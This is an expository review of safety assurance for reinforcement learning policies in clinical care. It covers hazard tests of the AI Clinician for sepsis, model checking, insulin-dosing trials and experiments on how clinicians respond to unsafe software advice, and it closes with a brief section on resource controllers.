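Safety engineers decide which recommendations could harm a patient, then check how often the policy makes them, instead of estimating its average return. When researchers did this for the AI Clinician, its recommendations were dangerous slightly less often than clinicians' recorded decisions. Retraining further reduced the number of dangerous recommendations, but most remained.

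### From a hazard to a test

The researchers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If a test fails, the developers return to an earlier stage and may have to change the requirement itself. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that developers have since applied the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

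To turn a hazard into a test, engineers start with the whole system, including the people who check the software's output. They work out how the model could contribute to the hazard and express that in measurable terms. For untreated low blood pressure, clinicians have to choose a pressure threshold, a minimum dose and an acceptable failure rate. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what its written requirements specify.

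Each requirement then needs at least one verification activity that uses data the developers have not seen. Otherwise they might fix the particular test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. A reinforcement learning policy also affects what happens next, so a series of individually reasonable actions can end badly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* therefore replaces fixed datasets with plans for training and test runs. In its delivery-vehicle example, the vehicle reached its destination in 60.8% of 500 random trials and spent an average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones, which seemed to meet the requirements of 60% and 20 steps. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, the success rate was 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones was 23.5 steps.

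The targeted trials exposed a weakness that the random trials had missed. The random trials were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because a success rate of 60.8% over 500 trials is compatible with a true rate between 56.5% and 65.1%. An average also cannot verify the 20-step limit, since that limit applies to every mission.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Expert clinicians defined four scenarios in which a patient receives far too little or far too much of the two treatments the policy controls. The scenarios use mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The last column shows how often clinicians made the unsafe decision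 when the scenario's conditions applied.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Vasopressor overdose | Arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 μg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
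| Untreated fluid shortage | Arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg, venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Fluid overload | Arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Of the 984,269 recorded clinician decisions, 21,489 (2.2%) met at least one of these definitions. The four counts in the table add up to 1,000 more than this total, presumably because some decisions met two definitions. On the same records, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations, 6.6% fewer than clinicians. It did better in three scenarios, but the difference for untreated fluid shortage, which had only 661 records, was not statistically significant. The other differences are less certain than they look because the significance tests treated records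 as independent, even though each patient contributes many.

The overall rate of 2.2% looks small because most patients at most times met none of the four conditions. More than half of the records with an arterial pressure below 55 mmHg showed little or no treatment. This hazard accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the two kinds of overdose.

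### Retraining with a penalty

According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the safety analysis found that the AI Clinician had no hard rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous recommendations. Festor and colleagues added a penalty rather than a rule, subtracting 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician's decision in the training data met one of the four definitions. They then retrained the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each treatment and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 points was needed to change the policy.

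The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy, but still 1.9% of all records.

A policy trained with a penalty for unsafe recommendations will make one anyway if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. If survival still scores +100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. The policy will therefore recommend withholding treatment from a patient with very low blood pressure whenever it estimates that this raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. When few similar patients went untreated, chance alone can produce such an estimate.

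Grouping patients into states can weaken the penalty further. If the retrained version still gave one recommendation for each of the original's 750 states, some states probably included patients on both sides of a threshold. In a state where one untreated patient in five had a pressure below 55 mmHg, the average penalty for withholding treatment would be only 6 points.

The published totals imply that the retrained policy was still far from meeting a strict requirement. Festor and colleagues report that it did better than clinicians in all four scenarios. Clinicians made 6,859 unsafe decisions in the three scenarios other than untreated low blood pressure, so the retrained policy made at most that many in those three. At least 12,070 of its 18,929 unsafe recommendations must therefore have left low blood pressure untreated, or at least 41% of the 29,089 records with that condition. A requirement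 to recommend treatment in 99.9% of those records would allow only about 29 such recommendations.

Festor and colleagues counted all these recommendations in the data they had used for training. The count shows that the penalty changed the policy, but AMLAS would also require a count on separate records. They acknowledge that they did not carry out AMLAS's data management and deployment stages.

Festor and colleagues also conclude that the policy became safer without a substantial loss of performance. Off-policy evaluation gave median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On a scale from −100 to +100, 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that one in 400 died under the original policy. Neither death rate is believable, because about 22% of patients in the original AI Clinician's data died. The retrained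 policy's lower value is also hard to interpret, as Festor and colleagues point out, because its reward includes the new penalties. Scoring both policies with the original reward would separate the effect of the penalties from any change in expected survival, but the estimator would still have to be credible.

### Why clinicians made the decisions labelled unsafe

Comparison with current practice is a legitimate way to set an acceptable level of risk, and Hawkins and colleagues list it as an option. The comparison works only if most of the clinicians' 21,489 decisions were mistakes, and many may not have been.

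Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe decision. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, perhaps because they judged these patients well enough to tolerate it. Other untreated patients may have been dying and receiving only comfort care. The researchers tried to exclude such patients but expect some remained.

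Clinicians also sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately. Arteries can narrow after bleeding around the brain, and clinicians may use vasopressors to push blood through them. The patient's record then has a high blood pressure and a high vasopressor dose, which matches the definition of an overdose.

Clinicians may also have acted on something missing from the records. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the example of fluid lost in ways that nobody can record electronically. The software might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A clinician may also ignore a strange blood result that probably came from a sampling error.

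A lower count than the clinicians' could therefore mean that the policy avoided a clinician's mistake, or that it recommended treatment the clinician had a good reason to withhold. Expert reviewers could distinguish these cases by reading a sample of the full patient notes. Without such a review, the 12% reduction shows that the policy follows the four written rules more often, but not that it harms fewer patients.

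### Hazards outside the four scenarios

The definitions cover only extreme decisions. A patient whose blood pressure stays at 58 mmHg for 12 hours without treatment does not add to the count, although the traditional target is 65. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds, and the result did not depend on one cut-off. They did not define a scenario based on how long low pressure lasts. They also name hazards that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

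The four scenarios would also fail to detect an abrupt change between two doses that are each acceptable. The AI Clinician bases each recommendation on the patient's current state and can therefore recommend a high vasopressor dose in one period and none in the next. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had already drawn attention to policies that ignore earlier states when they recommend vasopressors.

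Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, dealt with this hazard for a different sepsis policy. They mapped the clinical workflow, looked for hazards at each step, and then changed the model's design to limit sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In their workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the software's recommendation, then makes the final decision after seeing it. Recording both choices shows how often the software changes the doctor's mind, including when its advice is bad.

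A workflow analysis is more likely than a list of drug doses to reveal hazards that involve people and equipment. It cannot prove that the team has found every hazard, so a safety case has to explain how the team searched and what they left out.

### Calculating the probability of an unsafe state

Festor's test examines one recommendation at a time. A hospital might also want to know how likely a patient is to reach a dangerous condition at any point during treatment. Probabilistic model checking calculates that probability exactly for a model with a limited number of states.

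In a small example, a patient is fragile, improving, discharged or in the unsafe state of low blood pressure. The policy has a choice only when the patient is fragile. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

| Current state and treatment | Improving | Fragile | Low pressure | Discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fragile, give vasopressor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
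| Improving, no drug | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Choosing a policy removes the rows it never uses. A policy that waits keeps the first and third rows, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Let F be the probability that a fragile patient ever reaches low pressure, and I the same probability for an improving patient. Each equals the average over the possible next states:

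F = 0.5 I + 0.2 F + 0.3

I = 0.2 F + 0.1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.7 F = 0.35, so F is 0.5. For the policy that gives a vasopressor, the first equation becomes F = 0.5 I + 0.4 F + 0.1, and F falls to 0.3. If at most 40% of fragile patients may reach low pressure, only the vasopressor policy meets the requirement.

Simulating 1,000 patients would give an answer within about 3 percentage points of the exact one. The exact calculation can also find very rare events that a simulation might miss, and it can search over every possible policy. Here the better of the two fixed choices is the best possible policy, so no trained controller could meet a requirement of 20%.

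The answer is exact only for the numbers in the table. If the 0.1 chance that an improving patient's pressure falls came from two cases among 20 recorded patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.32. Under the vasopressor policy, F always equals that chance plus 0.2, so F could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.52, and the policy might not meet the requirement even though it passed the check. Confounding in the records could move F further. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that a formal model is valid.

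They also require a justification for how a written requirement was translated into a formula, a step where mistakes are easy to make. In the delivery-vehicle example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed formulas swap the two codes, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably confined to the text.

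### What COOL-MC verified for sepsis policies

The program COOL-MC performs this kind of calculation for learned policies. It starts from the initial state, computes the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. It then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, an established model checker. Because it includes only the states that can be reached under the policy, it can sometimes handle models that are too large to check in full.

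Gross applied this method to the ICU-Sepsis simulator in 2026. The full model has 112,821 transitions between states, and the trained policy's chain has 35,045. The calculation showed how the policy reached the highest survival probability possible in the simulator. About 21.6% of simulated patients survived without receiving fluids or vasopressors. In 54.1% of stays, the policy at some point gave the maximum fluid dose with no vasopressor, and in 10.3% it gave the maximum dose of both.

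A search over all policies showed that, whatever the policy, at least 44.3% of patients in the simulator reach a high organ failure score at some point, and at least 18.7% reach a state with both a high score and low blood pressure. At least 5.3% die without ever having low blood pressure, so a policy could meet every requirement about low blood pressure and those patients would still die. A safety team can use such limits to identify, before training, requirements that are impossible to meet in the simulator.

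These results do not yet amount to a hazard test like Festor's. Gross defined low blood pressure as the lowest quarter of values, not as a pressure clinicians consider dangerous. Each state also averages a group of patients, so a state with an acceptable average can include patients with very low pressure. The policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states, and it is crucial to know how many of those are low-pressure states. Gross says the program could calculate the probability of withholding vasopressors at low pressure, but does not report it.

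During training, a shield treated an action as safe only if it was among the best for survival in the simulator, and replaced any other action. The shield had no separate list of clinical hazards. COOL-MC also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so to check for sudden dose changes, an analyst would have to add the previous dose to each state. This could multiply the number of states by up to 25.

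### Penalties, exclusions and abstention

A hard exclusion removes a dose from the options before the policy chooses:

recommended dose = the dose with the highest Q(s,a) among those that no rule excludes

The rule should check the patient's own measurements, because the average for a state can be safe even when the patient's value is dangerous. Training should apply the same rule. Otherwise, the value it assigns to a treatment may depend on a later dose that the software will block.

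If the AI Clinician had applied Festor's four definitions in this way, its count of unsafe recommendations would have been zero by construction. A test on patient records would then mainly check for programming errors. Evaluators would need other evidence to judge whether the rules are right and whether the remaining options are good for the patient.

A rule excluding the highest vasopressor dose at high blood pressure would block that dose even when the patient with narrowed brain arteries needed it, whereas a penalty would leave room for an exception. But the policy can make a sensible exception only if the data show why this patient is different, and in Festor's data that reason was often missing. Strict rules are easier to justify when the software only gives advice, because the clinician can still make the exception. Under closed-loop control, a wrong rule or a faulty pressure reading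 could cause the controller to withhold a necessary dose until someone intervened.

In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, more than half of patients reach low blood pressure under any policy, so a hospital can forbid the software from ignoring low blood pressure but cannot forbid the condition itself. For outcomes like this, which no rule can exclude, a limit on probability or average cost is more suitable. Yan and Shen (2025) combine a limit on a safety cost, which represents medical knowledge about dangerous physiological values, with a restriction to treatments that the data support. The cost limit lets designers set the permitted amount of harm directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. They report 78% lower estimated mortality than under clinicians' decisions. As with the AI Clinician's 99.5, a gain this large is more likely to reflect a weakness in the estimate than a treatment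 that would save so many patients.

Abstention suits hazards in which the software recommends too much treatment. If there is little evidence about a very high dose, the software can withhold a recommendation, and the clinician decides without a misleading suggestion. When the hazard is untreated low blood pressure, abstaining could leave the patient untreated, because a busy clinician may take the lack of a recommendation to mean that no action is necessary. The requirement for that hazard therefore has to include an alert whenever the policy abstains.

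The software must also alert the clinician when rules conflict. For a patient with low arterial pressure, low venous pressure and heart failure, one rule would require fluid and, if the list grew as Festor and colleagues propose, another would restrict it. If the rules are enforced through penalties, the relative sizes of the penalties would settle the conflict without alerting the clinician, and the designers may have chosen those sizes for other reasons. If the software instead excludes doses that break a rule, it could have no permitted dose left. It should then pass the decision to the clinician and show which rules conflict.

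## Trials with clinicians and patients

Few researchers have tried a reinforcement learning policy on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained policies offline. Forty-five tested the policy only on past records, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial with people. Both simulator studies were about insulin for type 1 diabetes. The three trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. More than a quarter of the 50 studies were about sepsis, but none of those included a prospective trial. VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds, so it didn't test a learned policy on patients either.

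### From silent running to a randomised trial

Developers can bring a policy closer to patients in stages, each of which answers a different question.

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software processes live hospital data, but clinicians don't see its advice | Does it work with data as they arrive on the ward? |
| Expert review | Specialists rate its advice on real cases, ideally without knowing who or what produced it | Do specialists find the advice reasonable? |
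| Supervised use | Clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it | What do they accept, change or reject? |
| Single-arm study | Every participant receives care guided by the software | Is such care practical, and does it cause obvious harm? |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients receive care guided by the software | Are outcomes better than under usual care, or at least no worse? |

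Silent running can find faults that tests on past records miss. For example, an archive may list a blood result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the ward received it an hour later. But clinicians still choose the treatment during a silent run, so patients' outcomes don't directly show how the policy would perform. Estimating the policy's value therefore requires off-policy evaluation, which brings problems of matching and confounding.

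Expert review can expose absurd doses, but it favours policies that agree with current opinion, so specialists would give a poor rating to a better treatment that they distrust. Supervised use and single-arm studies often overlap, since a clinician usually approves each dose in both. Neither has a comparison group, so only the randomised trial can separate the software's effect from everything else that happens to a patient in hospital.

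### RL-DITR

One of the three trials in Frost's review tested RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their bodies respond poorly to insulin, and many people with the disease eventually need injections. Hospital doctors adjust the dose from day to day.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dosing system developed and tested on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. A patient model predicts how glucose will change over seven periods of each day. A policy tries doses on this model and learns which keep glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate clinicians' doses so that its own would stay within a reasonable range.

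The patient model's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.13 mmol/L on the internal test records and 2.28 on the external ones, while the target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. With an average error, a patient predicted to be at a safe 5.5 could actually be at 3.4, which is hypoglycaemic. The policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units on the internal records, but this measures how closely the policy imitated clinicians, not whether it would benefit patients. Wang and colleagues also found that patients had better glucose control when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The AI Clinician's developers had used the same kind of argument, and Gottesman and colleagues had shown that even random doses could produce this pattern in sepsis.

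In the next stage, 15 doctors and the software each proposed doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of experts set the reference doses. The software's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for doctors with one to three years of experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven years, and 0.95 for those with eight to 20 years. The panel also rated the proposed doses for safety and effectiveness without knowing their source, and placed the software slightly below the most experienced doctors and above the other two groups.

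In an external review of 45 patients, experts compared plans side by side and preferred the software's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons. When they repeated the comparisons at least two weeks later, they preferred it in 65.8%. The experts were therefore consistent, but they could still have been wrong about which dose would work better.

Wang and colleagues then installed the software in the hospital's information system, and endocrinologists assessed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. They found about 70% of the regimens acceptable at first. At a second review, again at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. It could also mean that the endocrinologists had begun to check the advice less carefully, and adoption rates cannot show which explanation is right.

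The last stage was a single-arm trial in 16 hospital patients, whose doctors used the software for five days and adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (defined as an episode that required clinical intervention) or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids that can become dangerous), but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harm.

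The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled. They received regular hospital meals and daily attention to their insulin, which should lower glucose whoever chooses the dose. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a large randomised trial.

### The iNCDSS trial

A later randomised trial from the same hospital tested a different system, iNCDSS. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with senior endocrinologists. The trial is easy to mistake for a test of RL-DITR because both systems recommend insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and several researchers worked on both.

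iNCDSS does not use reinforcement learning. The trial's *Study protocol* describes an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, and states that the system's purpose is to mimic how senior endocrinologists adjust insulin. This is supervised learning. The model treats recorded doses as the right answers and has no reward to maximise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, had built it from the records of 3,275 patients and tried it in a single-arm study. Ying and colleagues cite that work as the basis for their trial and do not cite the RL-DITR paper.

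The trial took place in the endocrinology wards of three Shanghai hospitals. After one day in which doctors directed every patient's insulin treatment, 75 patients were randomly assigned to iNCDSS and 74 to dosing by senior doctors for five days. In the iNCDSS group, doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning round and could reject it. A sensor recorded glucose throughout to measure the outcome, but neither patients nor doctors saw its readings, so the sensor did not influence treatment.

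| Outcome over five days | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL (mean) | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL (mean) | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2 points (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Time above 250 mg/dL (mean) | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |
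| Mean glucose | 139.9 mg/dL | 144.4 mg/dL | −4.5 mg/dL (−13.5 to 4.4) |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the software was worse than the doctors by less than a chosen margin, in this case 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval's lower limit was −2.7 points, or about 39 fewer minutes a day, so the software passed. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that iNCDSS was better.

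The comparison group depended on three senior doctors, who also co-wrote the paper and knew which patients were theirs. The software had to meet the standard set by these doctors' skill, and doctors at other hospitals might set a higher or lower one.

To assess safety, Ying and colleagues counted patients with a finger-prick glucose reading below 54 or above 360 mg/dL and found no significant difference between the groups. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia (glucose below 40 mg/dL, or an episode that required another person's help). The only other adverse event they describe in the iNCDSS group was a bruise from the glucose sensor.

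This safety record also depended on human oversight. Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), and the eight they did not adopt may have included the most dangerous. Under the protocol, if a patient's glucose fell below 3.0 or rose above 20.0 mmol/L, a committee of two independent chief physicians would review the software's regimen and withdraw the patient if it disagreed. The committee apparently never withdrew anyone, since the seven patients in the iNCDSS group who left early did so because of discharge from hospital or a sensor error. Patients treated with iNCDSS in a hospital without such a committee would have less protection than those in the trial.

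The trial also shows how misleading a single-arm result can be. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, 23 patients used iNCDSS for about a week, and their glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, an even larger fall than in the RL-DITR trial. But when Ying and colleagues compared the software with senior doctors, mean glucose differed by only 4.5 mg/dL (0.25 mmol/L), and the difference could have been due to chance. Although the two studies measured glucose differently, good hospital care probably accounts for most of a fall like the one in the first study.

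iNCDSS imitates senior endocrinologists and, as expected, did about as well as they do. This is evidence that doctors can use insulin software safely on a specialist ward with daily review. It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because a learned policy can improve on clinicians only by departing from what they do, and it has the least evidence to support those departures.

### Other randomised trials in 2025 and 2026

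*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025. It found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis or serious adverse events, but described the trials as small and short. It grouped the systems into closed-loop delivery, decision support and dose calculators, and conversational software. None of these categories is specific to reinforcement learning, so the favourable safety results provide little evidence about it.

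One of the seven trials tested AIDANET, a closed-loop system for type 1 diabetes, in six adults for a week. Its neural network replaces a conventional control algorithm and gives nearly the same insulin doses, but it needs far less memory than the earlier version, which is useful in a small device. The patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for an average of 1.6% of the time. Like iNCDSS, the network reproduces an existing way of choosing doses, so the trial did not test a newly learned treatment strategy.

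A further trial may show whether insulin software works outside specialist wards. Syfrah (2024), a website that reproduces trial registry entries, lists a randomised trial of 140 patients on general wards at Zhongshan Hospital, where Wang and colleagues tested RL-DITR. The trial was still recruiting in August 2025 and due to finish in May 2026. The entry doesn't specify the algorithm, which could be RL-DITR, iNCDSS or something else. The outcomes include episodes of high and low glucose, but the trial excludes people with a history of severe or repeated hypoglycaemia, who are among those most at risk from a wrong dose.

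Other reinforcement learning systems remain at an earlier stage. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a policy, learned from a registry of past cases, that recommends treatments for a common stomach infection. The developers write that doctors should not yet use it to make decisions for new patients.

### Why the clinician is part of the system

Because clinicians can change or ignore the software's advice, the chance that a patient receives an unsafe dose has two parts:

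P(unsafe dose) = P(unsafe advice) × P(unsafe dose | unsafe advice) + P(safe advice) × P(unsafe dose | safe advice)

where the vertical bar means "given". Hazard tests on past records, such as the one that counted the AI Clinician's unsafe recommendations in 2022, measure only P(unsafe advice). The other probabilities depend on clinicians. If they catch nearly every bad recommendation, imperfect software can be safe to use. If they follow everything, its errors reach the patient. Software can also reduce harm by changing a dose that the clinician would have got wrong without it.

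A trial's result may therefore not apply to other users of the same software. In the iNCDSS trial, the recommendations went to doctors on endocrinology wards, who adjust insulin every day. A surgeon or a newly qualified doctor might accept a dose that an endocrinologist would question, so the software's errors would be more likely to reach patients.

### AI Clinician advice on a screen

Researchers at Imperial College London have measured how intensive care doctors respond to advice on sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients whose data they saw on a computer. Each doctor went through 16 cases, the first four for practice.

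The doctors saw some cases with the patient's data alone. In others, they also saw what doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the typical patient in the group to which the AI Clinician had assigned the case. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how each kind of information changed the dose.

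| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose | Shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 μg/kg/min |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 mL/h | 0.05 μg/kg/min |
| AI Clinician's doses with explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 μg/kg/min |

The AI Clinician's advice changed doctors' doses significantly with or without the explanation, and the explanation added no further influence. The effect of seeing other doctors' doses was not significant. Doctors rated the explanations as not very useful, with averages of about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not predict whether a doctor stayed close to the recommended dose. Some commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. A list of measurements that match a group average does not give a medical reason for a dose, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

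Doctors' opinions of the software were a poor guide to its influence on them. On average, they rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5, yet they changed their doses when they saw its advice. Neither their attitude to AI nor their years of experience reliably predicted how closely they followed the advice.

The advice also made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual choice, but more varied when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors followed the higher recommendation and others refused. A hospital that introduces such software to make treatment more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for patients when the software recommends higher doses than usual.

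The experiment had no correct dose to compare against, so it could not show whether the advice made treatment better or worse. It also did not test the effect of clearly dangerous advice.

### Unsafe advice at the bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The test took place in a mock intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion if they were senior themselves). They then saw the software's advice and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation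 if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves, instead of taking it from the AI Clinician, so that they could control which recommendations were unsafe. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which gave far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the software had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

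Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes cases in which the doctor asked for senior help without stopping the recommendation. Doctors stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations, only asked for help with another seven, and did neither for about six.

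Counting requests for help as successes is generous. Doctors had already asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the later requests may have had nothing to do with the unsafe recommendation. A request also protects the patient only if a senior doctor is available and disagrees with the software. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available.

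The question about stopping automatic treatment also misses some of the harm, because a doctor could refuse to let the machine act and still move their own dose towards its advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 μg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe advice was further from what doctors had planned, so even a partial move towards it could be large. Fluid doses showed the reverse pattern, shifting by an average of 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

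Each recommendation came with four explanations. One described in words how much better the software rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, and another predicted the effect on short-term mortality. The other two listed the most important measurements and the most influential past patients. Eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the software's screen when the advice was unsafe. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised unsafe advice mainly from the dose itself. Because every recommendation came with explanations, the experiment cannot show how many errors doctors would have caught without them.

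In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had planned to stop, but this shows that a second person at the bedside does not always make treatment safer.

### From the mock ward to a real one

Doctors would probably catch fewer errors in practice than in the mock ward, where they had no other patients and no time pressure, and where a third of the recommendations were unsafe. People tend to check software less when it is nearly always right, and the 98.9% adoption rate in the iNCDSS trial suggests that doctors may rarely have reason to disagree. But the mock ward may also have made errors harder to catch, because doctors made a single decision for each patient and could not watch how the patient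 responded.

It also matters how often doctors reject safe recommendations. Suppose they responded in the same way to software that made unsafe recommendations 1.9% of the time, the rate for the retrained AI Clinician on past records. In 1,000 decisions, they would reject 16 of the 19 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 981 safe ones, so only about one in 20 of the rejected recommendations would be unsafe. Many of the rejections of safe recommendations would do no harm, since doctors can reasonably disagree about sepsis doses, but they would also remove much of any benefit the policy could offer.

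This problem is harder for reinforcement learning than for software like iNCDSS. Doctors can easily accept a dose close to the one they would have chosen, but a policy meant to outperform them must sometimes recommend something different. At the bedside, a better dose that looks strange may be hard to distinguish from a mistake. Festor and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for users, who have to filter out harmful advice without rejecting advice that is new and better.

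Trials can collect evidence on whether advice changes doctors' doses if doctors enter their own dose before the advice appears, as they did in the mock ward and in the sepsis workflow that Jia, Lawton and colleagues designed. An adoption rate alone doesn't separate the cases in which the advice changed the dose, for better or worse, from the many in which the doctor would have chosen the same dose anyway.

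## Measuring resource controllers in simulators, testbeds and production

Most measurements of learned resource controllers come from simulators and small test clusters, although engineers can test a controller on real machines. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) observe in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that, after more than a decade of research, operators still do not use reinforcement learning at scale to manage their services.

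### What the controllers decide and how operators score them

An autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program, called replicas, or the share of processor and memory that each copy gets. A scheduler chooses which job runs next and on which machine. In video streaming, a bitrate controller decides how much data to request as the connection's bandwidth changes. Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. An operator can redirect requests to another server within seconds, but the effects of moving a whole service to other machines can take hours to appear and are hard to reverse.

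Operators track utilisation, the share of reserved capacity that programs use, because low utilisation raises cost. They also track tail latency and violations of the service-level objective, which show whether users get their responses in time. Recovery time is the time from a disturbance, such as a traffic surge, until the service meets its objective again. A controller that raises utilisation leaves less spare capacity, so it may save money in normal operation but recover more slowly from disturbances.

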